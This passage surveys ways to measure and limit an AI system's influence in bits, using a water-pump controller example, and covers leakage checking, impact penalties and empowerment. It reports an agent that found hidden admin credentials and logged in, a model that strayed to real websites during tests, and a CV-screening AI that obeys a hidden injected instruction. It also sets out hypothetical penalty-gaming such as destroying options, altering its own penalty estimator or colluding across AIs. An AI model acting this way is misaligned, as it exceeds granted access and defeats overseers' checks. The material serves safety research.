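| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.296 bits | 0.570 bits |
| 2 | 22.6% | 30.0% | 24.7% | 0.313 bits | 0.472 bits |
| 3 | 20.8% | 33.4% | 24.9% | 0.321 bits | 0.417 bits |
| In the long run | 0% | 42.2% | 57.8% | 0.349 bits | 0.349 bits |

Progress is slow near the end here. By then a0 scores only 0.003 bits less than a2 and a3, so each round removes just 0.2% of a0's remaining weight. But the upper bound is valid in every round, so a verifier can stop as soon as the bound falls below the permitted limit. Anyone can check the result by repeating the first two steps once.

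Both calculations need the whole table, which can be enormous. If the controller plans its settings for 30 nights at once, there are 4³⁰ possible plans, so the table has about 10¹⁸ rows.

### Running copies side by side

The code of a world model is usually far shorter than the table it generates, and for deterministic models a verifier can work directly from the code. One method is self-composition, which joins several copies of a program into one larger program. Yasuoka and Terauchi show how to use it to check a limit on min-entropy leakage. Checking a limit of q bits takes 2^q + 1 copies, with 2^q rounded down to a whole number.

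To check a limit of 1 bit on a deterministic version of the water network, the verifier makes three copies of it, each with its own pump setting. It then uses a solver to check whether any choice of settings gives three different pressures at the clinic. If no choice does, at most two pressures are possible and the limit holds. Otherwise, the solver returns such a choice as evidence that the limit fails. Because the three copies form one large program and the check concerns single runs of that program, ordinary verification tools can do it.

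The large program quickly becomes unwieldy. If one copy has 1,000 possible states, three copies have a billion combinations between them.

### Counting with two copies

The counting formula in Finkbeiner and colleagues' algorithm needs only two copies of the system, whatever the limit. One copy follows the reference trajectory, and the other follows the trajectories to be counted. The algorithm searches for a reference trajectory that allows too many different courses of the protected variables.

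It first checks whether the number of courses is infinite, by looking for linked loops in the diagram of the system's states. Suppose one loop keeps the pressure normal every night and has an exit to another loop where the pressure is always low. The system can go round the first loop any number of times before leaving, and each number gives a different course, so there are infinitely many courses.

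If there are no such loops, two different trajectories must differ within the first N steps, where N is the number of states in the combined diagram, so the algorithm only has to count sequences of length N. It works backwards from the loops where trajectories end and finds the reference trajectory with the highest count. Researchers call this maximum model counting because it combines counting with a search for the worst case.

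The memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the limit, because a counter that goes up to a million needs only 20 binary digits. It grows polynomially with the number of states, but a model with 30 on/off variables can have a billion states.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested a prototype on an 8-bit passcode checker, a small circuit with 9 bits of memory and 55 logic gates. They compared counting with an existing tool that runs copies of the program side by side, and stopped any run after an hour.

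| Limit on the leak | Time using copies | Time using counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.3 seconds | 1 second |
| 2 bits | 0.4 seconds | 1 second |
| 3 bits | 1.3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 4 bits | 97 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 5 bits | over an hour | 8 seconds |
| 6 bits | over an hour | 335 seconds |
| 8 bits | over an hour | over an hour |

Every run that finished found a violation, so these times show how long it takes to detect that a program breaks a limit. Proving that a program meets a limit may take longer, because the counter can't stop early.

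Counting becomes faster than copying only once the limit reaches 4 bits, which is too loose to help much against harm. In a deterministic system, only a limit of 0 bits bounds harm by itself, and checking that takes just two copies.

Sahai and colleagues later verified a version of the passcode checker for passcodes of any length, in 4.69 seconds. Their method pairs each trajectory with a different solution of a simpler formula, so the number of solutions is an upper limit on the number of trajectories. It bounds the number of solutions without listing them, using rules such as "one more binary digit at most doubles the count".

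They had to write 10 annotations by hand to guide the proof, mostly facts that stay true throughout a run. A harder case, a storage system that hides which records its user is reading, needed 142. For the passcode checker, they proved only that an n-bit passcode leaks at most n bits, which is a weak limit because no deterministic checker could leak more.

Lacombe and Bardin report that exact general-purpose counters scale badly and can fail even on trivial examples. The approximate counter ApproxMC is more efficient, but its count falls within a chosen margin of error only with a chosen probability. It adds random conditions, each ruling out about half the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If 50 solutions remain after ten such conditions, the original total was about 50 × 2¹⁰, or 51,200.

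Taking the logarithm makes the margin of error less important. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only 1 bit, which hardly matters if the limit is 30 bits. But a verifier also has to allow for the small chance that the estimate falls outside its margin.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

These difficulties are partly unavoidable. Yasuoka and Terauchi classified the problem for Boolean programs, in which each variable is either true or false. The table gives their results for deciding whether a deterministic program with equally likely inputs meets a limit on min-entropy leakage. The same results hold for both capacities.

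| Problem | Class | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, limit fixed in advance | coNP-complete | A short piece of evidence can refute the limit, but finding it may take exponential time |
| No loops, limit supplied with the program | PP-hard | At least as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula |
| Loops allowed | PSPACE-complete | Needs only a moderate amount of memory, but may take exponential time |

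Three runs are enough to show that a program exceeds a fixed limit of 1 bit. Checking noninterference in programs without loops is also coNP-complete, so by this classification a small fixed limit is no harder to check than a limit of zero. If the limit can be any number, the evidence might no longer be short. For example, a limit of 40 bits might require a trillion runs.

Yasuoka and Terauchi do not determine the complexity class of checking Shannon leakage against a fixed limit. They had shown earlier that self-composition doesn't work for this problem with any number of copies, because no finite set of runs can show that the limit is exceeded.

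Comparing how much two programs leak can be easier than measuring how much either one leaks. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that deciding which of two loop-free programs leaks more for equally likely inputs is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. But deciding whether one leaks no more than the other for every distribution is only coNP-complete. The first program never leaks more if every pair of inputs that gives different outputs in the first also gives different outputs in the second.

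A verifier could use this when the town replaces a pipe. If every pair of pump settings that gives different pressures in the new network also did so in the old one, the controller's capacity hasn't risen, and the verifier doesn't need to calculate it.

All these results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better on real programs. The results also assume deterministic programs, so they don't apply to most models of a water network.

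### Programs that use chance

*Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, by Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, presents a tool that calculates Clarkson and Schneider's contamination and suppression for small programs that make random choices. The results are exact apart from rounding. A user labels the trusted inputs, untrusted inputs and trusted outputs. The tool then follows every possible run, multiplies the probabilities along each one and adds up the results in a table.

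One example is the rigging of Libor, an interest rate calculated by averaging the estimates of several London banks. In the model, the true rate is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, and each of four banks estimates it to within one point. One randomly chosen bank is corrupt and wants to push the rate either up or down. That one-bit choice is the untrusted input, the true rate is the trusted input, and the Libor rate from the banks' reports is the trusted output. The tool also measures how much the individual reports reveal about which bank is corrupt.

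| The corrupt bank's strategy | Contamination | Suppression | Leak about the bank's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0 bits | 0.487 bits | 0 bits |
| Always report 1 or 4 | 0.789 bits | 1.083 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Shift its estimate by one point | 0.222 bits | 0.687 bits | 0.153 bits |
| Shift by one point, unless that would stand out | 0.171 bits | 0.648 bits | 0.108 bits |

The most cautious strategy has about a quarter less influence than the plain one-point shift and leaks about 30% less information about the culprit. Even when no bank cheats, the calculated Libor rate lacks nearly half a bit of information about the true rate, because honest estimates can also be wrong.

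A verifier can reuse the tool's probability table. If the verifier treats the AI's output as the untrusted input, the table's probabilities form the rows of the channel matrix, and its column maxima give the Bayes capacity.

Older tools that measure only ordinary leakage can also calculate contamination if they list the trusted inputs alongside the outputs. Chothia and colleagues show that this method overstates contamination when the attacker chooses an input after seeing the trusted ones. It doesn't do so if the verifier imposes the AI's outputs independently of everything else.

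The main obstacle is size, because the running time is proportional to the number of states. The tool handles about 4,000 states in seconds and about 4 million overnight, but a system with only 22 on/off variables already has about 4 million states.

### Growth over a long run

An AI controller may run for years, so its total influence matters as well as its influence on one night. Mestel proves that in a deterministic system with finitely many states, the largest possible min-entropy leakage over n steps grows either linearly in n or at most logarithmically. An algorithm can determine which case holds in time polynomial in the number of states.

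If the observer only watches, how fast the system's influence grows depends on the loops in its state diagram. A controller that can choose between two pressures every night has two loops through one state, so its influence grows by one bit a night.

Suppose the controller can shut down a pump only once a year and chooses only the start and end dates. There are 66,430 possible pairs of dates, so its influence is 16 bits. Mestel's own example is a scheduler that lets one user interrupt another in the same way, and its leakage grows as 2 log₂ n.

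Mestel calls logarithmic growth "safe" and linear growth "dangerous", but accepts that these labels won't suit every situation. They make sense for passwords, because logarithmic leakage speeds up an attacker's guessing only modestly. But logarithmic growth doesn't limit harm to the clinic, since one of those 66,430 choices is to leave the pump off nearly all year.

Mestel leaves systems that involve chance as an open problem, but one case is easy to calculate. If each night's pressure depends only on that night's setting and on randomness that is independent each night, the nightly sums of the column maxima multiply. For two nights with the full pump table, the sum is 1.58², or about 2.50. The Bayes capacity is then 1.32 bits, which is already too high for the harm formula to give a limit.

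The bound stays useful for longer with the random device that applies the controller's setting on only 1% of nights. For the baseline and one other setting, the column maxima add up to at most 1.01 each night and at most 1.01³⁰, or about 1.35, over 30 nights, so no event during that month can become more than 35 percentage points more likely than under the baseline. After 70 nights the sum can exceed 2, and the formula no longer gives a limit.

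### With samples only

An analyst who can't inspect a system's code has to estimate its influence by running it many times. LeakWatch does this for Java programs. It records the secret and the output of each run, then estimates how closely the two are related. F-BLEAU, a tool from 2019, trains a machine-learning classifier to guess the secret from the output and measures how often the classifier is right. This method works even when there are too many possible outputs to tabulate.

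A classifier that guesses well proves that there is leakage. One that guesses badly proves little, because a better classifier might succeed.

*NIFuzz* (2025) estimates information flow with a fuzzer, a program that searches for unusual behaviour by trying many varied inputs. The different outputs it finds give a lower bound on the system's influence, but it can miss rare outputs with large effects. If one output in a million opens a floodgate, a random sample of a thousand outputs has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

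Rare outcomes of a single output are also easy to miss. If an output cuts off the clinic's water with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/n.

Setting a3 fails on one night in ten, so 29 trials would have a 95% chance of revealing a failure. A setting that failed on one night in a thousand would still add 1 to the clinic's expected harm, but ruling it out would take about 3,000 nights without a failure, or more than eight years in the real town.

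A simulator could run those nights in minutes. But if the worst outcome had a harm of a billion, limiting its contribution to 1 would take three billion clean trials.

Each output also needs its own trials. If a controller has a million possible outputs and the verifier wants 95% confidence in all of them together, a standard correction raises the allowance from 3/n to about 17/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand then takes 17,000 trials of each output, or 17 billion in total. The results cover only the conditions in the trials, so a controller could pass them all in a wet year and still behave differently in a drought.

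### The size of a realistic world model

The examples that researchers have solved exactly are tiny compared with a town. *NIFuzz* describes a 2010 model checker that could establish leaks of up to 7 bits when its developers tested it on six fragments of real programs. The passcode circuit has 9 bits of memory. A modest world model might record the pressure at 100 points in the water network, each at one of ten levels, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible states. Chothia and colleagues' tool can process 4 million states overnight.

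Solver-based methods don't have to list every state, so they may be able to handle a large model. But their speed depends heavily on the model's structure, and water pressure follows continuous equations that the modellers would first have to convert into bits. Hand-written proofs like those of Sahai and colleagues can cover systems of any size, but each new system needs new annotations.

The data-processing inequality lets the verifier avoid much of this by calculating the limit at one narrow point. For the clinic's hill, the verifier needs only the junction's table, with a row for each pump setting. If the pressure also depends on 100 kinds of weather and which of ten pumps a crew is flushing, there are 1,000 tables of four rows each. That is a small calculation, provided the world model can supply reliable probabilities for the junction.

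This works because the controller has only four outputs. An AI that writes 100-character messages using only 26 letters and a space has about 10¹⁴³ possible outputs. No verifier could fill in a row for each one, but a filter that reduces them to 16 possible actions would shorten the table to 16 rows.

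## How have such measures been applied to AI systems?

The idea of limiting an AI's influence on the whole world goes back at least to a low-impact proposal that Armstrong and Levinstein wrote in 2015 and posted online in 2017. The proposal contains definitions and thought experiments but no tests. Researchers have since measured the influence of working AI systems in bits, mostly to train agents, rate their abilities or detect attacks.

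### Can anyone tell that the AI was switched on?

Armstrong and Levinstein in effect treat the AI's switch as a one-bit secret. The channel has two rows, "on" and "off", and a column for each possible future of the world. If the rows are identical, observing the future gives no information about the switch, and the AI has had no impact.

Leakage at the actual frequencies would be useless here, because the designers want the AI to start almost every time. If the start signal fails once in a million times, the switch has only 0.00002 bits of entropy. The mutual information could never exceed that, even if the AI transformed the planet. Comparing the two rows directly avoids this problem. The AI then maximises

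U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The task score has a maximum, so the AI can't make up for a large penalty by doing ever better at the task. In the version with billions of unrelated variables, the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(w|on) − P(w|off)|

where w is one combination of values of all the variables.

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. The variables also need only rough definitions. The designers could define the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire, and the comparison would still work in a future where the exchange has closed and the wire carries noise. But they have to leave out variables that reveal whether the AI was switched on, such as its own electricity use.

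The formula is flawed because adding irrelevant variables can lower R, as the pump example shows. Suppose R compares setting a0 ("off") with a3 ("on"). If the clinic's water pressure is the only variable, R is 0.10, from the nights without water. Adding ten fair coin tosses that the controller can't affect splits each pressure value into 1,024 equally likely combinations, and R falls to about 0.0001, although the clinic is no safer. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the differences, stays at 0.10. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that "softer" versions of their maximum could work.

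Even with that repair, the variables don't prove anything about the clinic. A clinic could lose its water without any predictable change in Dhaka's air pressure, which, unlike the junction below the hill, isn't on a causal path to anything in particular.

Another of their penalties uses a large set of utility functions, chosen to include whatever people might care about. R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the expected value of any of these functions. If the clinic's harm function is in the set, a2 brings a penalty of at least 0.48 and a3 at least 99.98. This penalty measures harm directly, but someone has to list what matters, and the billions of variables were meant to make such a list unnecessary.

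### How much of the future would give it away?

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider detectability. If nothing in the world today helps to settle whether someone lived in nineteenth-century London, that person presumably had very little impact. For an AI, they ask how much an ideal observer would have to know about the future to tell that the AI had been switched on. The observer receives a random sample of facts from, say, 50 years ahead, and divides the probability of those facts with the AI on by their probability with it off to get a likelihood ratio. R is the smallest fraction of all the facts that the sample must contain for the expected ratio or its inverse to exceed 10.

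An AI that reshapes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to detect its influence. R is therefore small when the impact is large, whereas a penalty should increase with impact. As printed, the formula would reward the AI for conspicuous effects, so its sign needs to be reversed.

It also doesn't separate minor harms from disasters. With a2 as the "on" setting, a low-pressure reading at the clinic is 25 times as likely as under a0, and a normal reading is about half as likely. Each reading occurs half the time under a2, so the expected ratio after one night is 12.8. With a3 the expected ratio is infinite, because the clinic never loses its water under a0. One night's reading is enough to pass the threshold in both cases, although a3 does 200 times as much expected harm.

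Chaotic processes such as the weather cause problems for all these measures. Comparing probabilities leaves out changes that nobody could have predicted, as with the voter's breakfast, but the result then depends on how good the forecaster is. An observer with unlimited computing power might always find some trace of the AI, so the detection measure counts how much data the observer needs.

Some predictable effects are also irrelevant. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass moved, this effect is far larger than killing every human.

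### Getting useful work out of a low-impact AI

A strict enough penalty might stop the AI from doing anything, because even the news that it had produced an answer could affect economic policy or later AI research in ways the AI could foresee. The designers could start with a very large penalty weight μ and lower it until the AI does something, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to being dangerous.

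One option is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty. A backup system sends a random message whenever the AI is off, and R compares only worlds in which the same message was sent. This penalises every other route by which the AI could affect the world, including the side branches that a calculation at the junction misses, but it does not make the message itself safe.

Another scheme uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other. Each cares only about worlds where the other is switched off, and must have a low impact in them. The laser misses without both coordinates, so a correct answer from either counts as low impact. Both therefore answer correctly, and the laser hits. As in Clarkson and Schneider's xor program, an output can seem to have no effect unless you consider the other input. In the same way, several AIs could do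 great damage together while each stayed within its limit. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' outputs, but call this a patch.

They also leave open what happens if the AI alters the part of itself that estimates the probabilities, since that part calculates the penalty.

### Empowerment: influence as something to seek

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a general replacement for the utility functions that engineers design by hand for each task. They proposed the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain, this measures both the agent's control over its surroundings and its ability to sense that control. If a pump controller has a gauge at the reservoir but none at the clinic, the measure counts its effects on the clinic only if they also show up at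 the reservoir. Many later papers replace sensor readings with the full state of the surroundings, which solves this problem only if that state includes the clinic.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that in a deterministic world with finitely many states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Newsome, McCamant and Song used the same count for attackers.

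Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, looking three moves ahead. It ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 5 to 16 outcomes. It was low in the corners, where walls block many moves. It was higher near a waiting passenger, even though the program had not been told that passengers mattered, because picking someone up gave the taxi a new way to change its surroundings.

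Researchers usually build agents that seek high empowerment. Jung and colleagues compare such an agent to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. In their experiments, agents that simply moved towards high empowerment learned to keep a pole balanced, since a fallen pole leaves few options. *C-STEP* (2026) uses the same idea to train mobile agents to act safely.

Using empowerment as a limit is harder than maximizing it, because its absolute size then matters. If positions are continuous and there is no noise, every action can lead to a slightly different state, and the measure no longer distinguishes between situations. Researchers therefore add a little artificial noise. The calculation in *C-STEP* shows that the amount of noise doesn't affect which states have the most empowerment, so an agent seeking those states can ignore the amount. But halving the noise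 adds 1 bit to every state's empowerment. Someone must therefore decide how small a difference counts before a limit of 5 bits can be interpreted.

The same measure can describe how an AI affects people's options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the empowerment of a human who acts alongside a robot. Empowerment here measures the flow of information from the human's actions to later states, with the robot's behaviour as part of the channel. A verifier could use this to check that people's own decisions still influence what happens when an AI is also acting.

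### Measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that browse websites and use software tools. Its method, EELMA, estimates the mutual information between an agent's action and the state of its surroundings a random number of steps later, given the current state. EELMA uses the actions the agent actually chose, so it estimates leakage, not capacity.

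EELMA trains neural networks to distinguish the text that came later in a run from texts taken from other runs. The networks produce one score from the current text alone and another from the current text plus the agent's action. The average difference between the scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

On two text-based puzzles small enough for an exact calculation, EELMA's estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 is a perfect match). The estimates also stayed accurate when the researchers reworded the descriptions. Simple counting treats "at x=2, y=1" and "x,y=2,1" as different places, and its typical error on one puzzle was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

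Song and colleagues then compared the estimates with how well agents did their tasks. They used older models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5.

| Test | How empowerment related to task scores |
|---|---|
| Websites: GitLab, Reddit and a shop's admin pages | Rose together, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Websites: shopping | No clear relation |
| Customer service: airline | Rose with model size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74), as task scores did |
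| Customer service: retail | Smaller models had higher empowerment but did worse |

In the retail test, the smaller models invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. Their actions affected what came next but did not help any customer. On the Reddit tasks, 40% of the runs by one Qwen model left the test site for outside websites such as the real reddit.com. This raised the model's estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. Song and colleagues regard the increase as artificial because they want to measure ability, but someone trying to limit an agent's influence would want to know about it.

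Another experiment used a website with an administrator's username and password hidden on it. GPT-4o, with a memory of one earlier step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. The average estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. The agents got no reward for logging in, so a score based on rewards wouldn't have flagged this step. A monitor might therefore use empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to something, without a list of everything it shouldn't access.

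True mutual information is never negative, but the estimate can be, because it is the difference between two approximations and isn't an upper or lower bound. A verifier couldn't use the estimate to prove that an agent stays within a limit.

The measure can also include effects that the action didn't cause. Each agent has a goal that the estimator isn't given. An agent that steps left because its goal is on the left will probably end up there, so its first step is a good predictor of where it finishes. If it had been forced to step right, it might have turned round and finished in the same place. Song and colleagues measured success at tasks throughout, but they did not measure harm.

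### From an input to the AI's output

Geometric Information Flow, the method in *GIF*, measures how much information flows from a stretch of an AI model's input to the next token, or piece of text, that the model produces. It therefore measures influence on the AI rather than the AI's influence on the world. In one example, an AI screening job applicants follows an instruction hidden in a CV to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

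A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers. The method considers what would happen if random noise of variance τ disturbed the numbers for one stretch of text, and how much the next token would reveal about that noise. An exact answer would take too long to compute, so the method replaces the model with a simpler channel that responds to tiny disturbances in the same way. The score is

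½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

where each λᵢ measures how strongly the model's output responds to a change in one direction. A computer-checked proof shows that the true flow is at most this score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee therefore applies to very small disturbances, and swapping one instruction for another is a large one. The number of bits also depends on τ, much as empowerment depends on the added noise.

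For these reasons the scores are more useful for ranking parts of the input than for setting a limit, and the main tests in *GIF* use only the ranking. The researchers ran six models on three sets of tasks involving hidden instructions or private data. They counted how many of the highest-ranked tokens came from parts the benchmarks labelled malicious or private. Given one run in which the agent broke the rules and one in which it didn't, the first had more of these tokens in its top 50 about 91% of the time. Ranking with GPT-5.5 instead gave 87% and cost about nine times as much.

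The benchmarks measured a kind of harm by recording whether an attack succeeded or private data leaked. The score itself doesn't measure harm, because a customer's address may come from an untrusted email and still be what the agent needs to deliver a parcel. The researchers therefore passed the highest-ranked text to a second language model, which decided whether to allow the action.

### Plasticity

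Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define a measure for everything an agent observes, over any period. For an agent in a particular environment, its plasticity is the total, over all steps, of

I(observations so far; next action | earlier observations outside the period, and earlier actions)

The period determines which observations count as the source of the flow. An agent that ignores what it observes has zero plasticity. An agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, so an attacker who steers an agent through its inputs is using its plasticity.

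Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period can't both be at their maximum. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has no control but receives plenty of new information. In the last room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control and receives some new information.

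The work is theoretical and does not measure harm. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. A pump controller that imposed a3 every night, whatever it observed, would have zero plasticity. Its empowerment would also be zero if one counts only the actions it takes, not those it could take, because the actions it takes never vary. The controller would therefore not count as an agent, even though the clinic would still lose its water one night in ten.

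## Where do entropy-based measures misjudge harm, and what corrects them?

A system can have no influence in bits and still do harm, like the controller that always imposes a3. Cases with many bits of influence and no harm are just as easy to construct. Most of these errors have a known correction, but each correction requires information that a plain limit in bits does not. Often that information is a judgement about what matters, which a generic limit on influence was supposed to make unnecessary.

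### Severity

Suppose the town's engineers want to reduce the controller's influence on the clinic by removing one of its settings.

| Settings allowed | Bayes capacity | Largest rise in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.66 bits | 99.98 |
| All but a2 | 0.14 bits | 99.98 |
| All but a3 | 0.57 bits | 0.48 |

By Bayes capacity, they should remove a2, which cuts the capacity by almost four-fifths but leaves all of the danger. If the limit were half a bit, the list with a3 would pass and the list without it would fail. Shannon capacity gives the same wrong order, with 0.06 bits without a2 and 0.26 bits without a3. This happens because a2 moves more probability away from the baseline than a3 does, and neither capacity depends on whether that probability ends up on "low" or "none".

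Amodei and colleagues give two extreme cases. An agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes has one bit of empowerment. An agent has the maximum possible empowerment if somebody in the room writes down everything it does, though the notes may affect nobody. A clerk at the waterworks who logs each night's pump setting would receive up to 2 bits a night, or 60 bits a month, far more than ever reaches the clinic. Amodei and colleagues conclude that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, not how much it changes them.

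In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) calculates the effect of seeking this useless kind of control. The agent's task depends on a hidden four-bit number, but the agent can also set an unrelated eight-bit variable to any value. An agent that maximizes empowerment chooses the eight-bit variable, learns nothing about the number, and succeeds at the task 6.2% of the time, the same rate as guessing among 16 numbers. Csaky corrects this with a relevance gate, which counts a controllable variable only if changing it would affect the agent's later reward or help the agent find out something the task depends on. With this and other corrections, the agent succeeds every time.

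A gate like this would remove the clerk's notebook from the town's calculation. But if the reward comes from the controller's specification, which covers only the reservoir and the mains, the gate would also remove the clinic. Csaky accepts that choosing which distinctions count is a normative part of designing the task.

The direct correction for severity is to limit the worst rise in expected harm:

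maxₐ [expected harm under a − expected harm under a0]

This puts a3 first, at 99.98, and a2 far behind, at 0.48. It requires a harm function, but a rough one may be enough. Setting a3 is worse than a2 whenever a night without water is more than five times as bad as a night of low pressure. People who disagree about whether it is 50 or 1,000 times as bad would still remove the same setting. They would need to agree on a number only to decide whether a particular setting stays within a limit.

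A harm function also separates improvements from damage. Suppose a new setting ended the clinic's occasional nights of low pressure, so that its row was 1, 0 and 0. Compared with a0, this setting has 0.03 bits of influence, about 20 times the 0.0014-bit limit that would guarantee harm rises by at most 1, so a strict limit in bits would forbid the repair. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes this objection to impact penalties in general. Penalizing good and bad changes alike makes the AI perform worse and gives it no reason to produce benefits that nobody asked for. The paper leaves open how to specify which changes are good.

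A possible compromise is to use distances between states, so that a small change counts for less than a large one. Oberman considers this for total variation distance, which can be the same for a trivial change and a catastrophic one. However, somebody would have to specify how far apart any two states are, and Oberman's model provides no way to do that.

### Rare disasters

Bayes capacity can also be small because the worst outcome is rare. Privacy researchers, who call this quantity maximal leakage, have the same problem with outputs that seldom occur but reveal a lot. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that averaging over such outputs can lead to a severe underestimate of the risk. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) proposes measuring each outcome separately:

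leakage of outcome y = log₂ [ maxₐ p(y|a) / p*(y) ]

Here p*(y) is again the average of the rows. If the four pump settings are equally likely, a normal reading at the clinic leaks 0.22 bits, a low reading 1.89 bits and a reading of no water 2 bits. These correspond to factors of 1.17, 3.70 and 4. Weighting each factor by how often its reading occurs gives an average of 1.58, and the base-2 logarithm of that average is the Bayes capacity, 0.66 bits. The most serious reading hardly affects the average because it occurs on only 2.5% of nights. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) therefore requires every outcome to stay under the limit separately.

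The average row depends on how often the AI gives each output, which a verifier shouldn't rely on. Comparing each output with the baseline avoids this:

p(y|a) ≤ 2^c × p(y|a0) for every output a and every value y

Differential privacy, a widely used standard for publishing statistics, has a similar form. It limits how much more likely any published result can become when one person's data changes.

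A limit on ratios has a convenient consequence for harm. Multiply both sides by the harm of y and add up over all values, and the result is

expected harm under a ≤ 2^c × expected harm under a0

This holds for any non-negative harm function, even one with no maximum. With c at 1 bit, expected harm can at most double, whereas a Bayes capacity of 1 bit doesn't limit the increase. The limit on c also applies to variables outside the model. If the junction is the only route to the hill and no junction pressure becomes more than twice as likely, nothing on the hill does either.

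Low pressure is 25 times as likely under a2 as under a0, so the limit must be at least 4.6 bits to permit a2. Expected harm is also 25 times as high under a2 as under a0. Under a3, the clinic can lose its water, which never happens under a0. The ratio is therefore infinite, and no limit of this kind would permit a3.

Ratios matter most when a few extreme outcomes account for most of the possible harm. For example, suppose an accident with a harm of a million has one chance in a trillion under the baseline. An AI that raises this to one chance in a thousand adds 1,000 to the expected harm. The relative entropy from the AI's row to the baseline is only 0.028 bits, and the Bayes capacity of the pair is 0.0014 bits. But the accident has become a billion times as likely, a ratio of 30 bits.

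*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result about training. Developers often train a language model to score highly on an imperfect reward while penalizing its relative entropy from the original model. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being hardly more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, the penalty prevents this. In both the theorem and the accident example, a little probability moves far into the tail, though the theorem concerns wasted effort rather than damage.

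A ratio limit forbids a great deal. In a deterministic system, any change produces a value that had zero probability under the baseline, so every finite limit amounts to noninterference. In a noisy system, a single harmless reading that never occurs under a0 disqualifies a setting. The random device that ignores the controller on 99% of nights doesn't help, because a3 would still cut off the water on one night in a thousand, and the baseline never does. Differential privacy handles this by adding noise until every result is possible whatever the data. At the waterworks, this would mean occasionally cutting off the clinic under the baseline too, so that a3 no longer stood out.

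A looser rule permits a small extra probability δ on top of what the ratio allows. Expected harm can then rise by an additional δ times the greatest harm, so the verifier again needs to know how bad the worst outcome is. The verifier must also estimate tiny baseline probabilities. A run of 3,000 nights without a failure is likely whether the baseline fails once in 10,000 nights or never, but the probability of failure permitted under a new setting depends on which is true.

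Ratio limits are easier to meet when the baseline is a person's ordinary behaviour. In a design called quantilization, the AI ranks the actions a trusted person might take and picks at random from the best 1%, in the same relative proportions as the person would. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as it was for the person. If a human operator would choose a3 by mistake on one night in 10,000, the AI would choose it on at most one night in 100. That may still be too often for the clinic, and the AI cannot use any plan that the operator would never have thought of.

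### Damage that every output causes

All the measures so far compare outputs with one another, so they miss damage that every output causes. Suppose the controller's electronics hold the valve on the clinic's branch pipe shut whenever the controller is running. The clinic then has no water under any setting, including a0. Every row is 0, 0 and 1, so the Bayes capacity is zero and all the ratios are 1. Even the limit on expected harm registers no rise, because a0 is as bad as the other settings.

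An AI penalized for its influence might bring about such a situation itself. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for its empowerment could destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Similarly, a controller could permanently sever the clinic's pipe, after which its influence on the clinic would be zero bits every night.

Adding a row for the town without the controller corrects the measure. If that row is 0.98, 0.02 and 0, the shut valve gives a Bayes capacity of 1 bit and raises expected harm by 999.98. For the severed pipe, the baseline has to come from before the controller acted. If the verifier recalculates it each night, the baseline will include the damage by the next morning.

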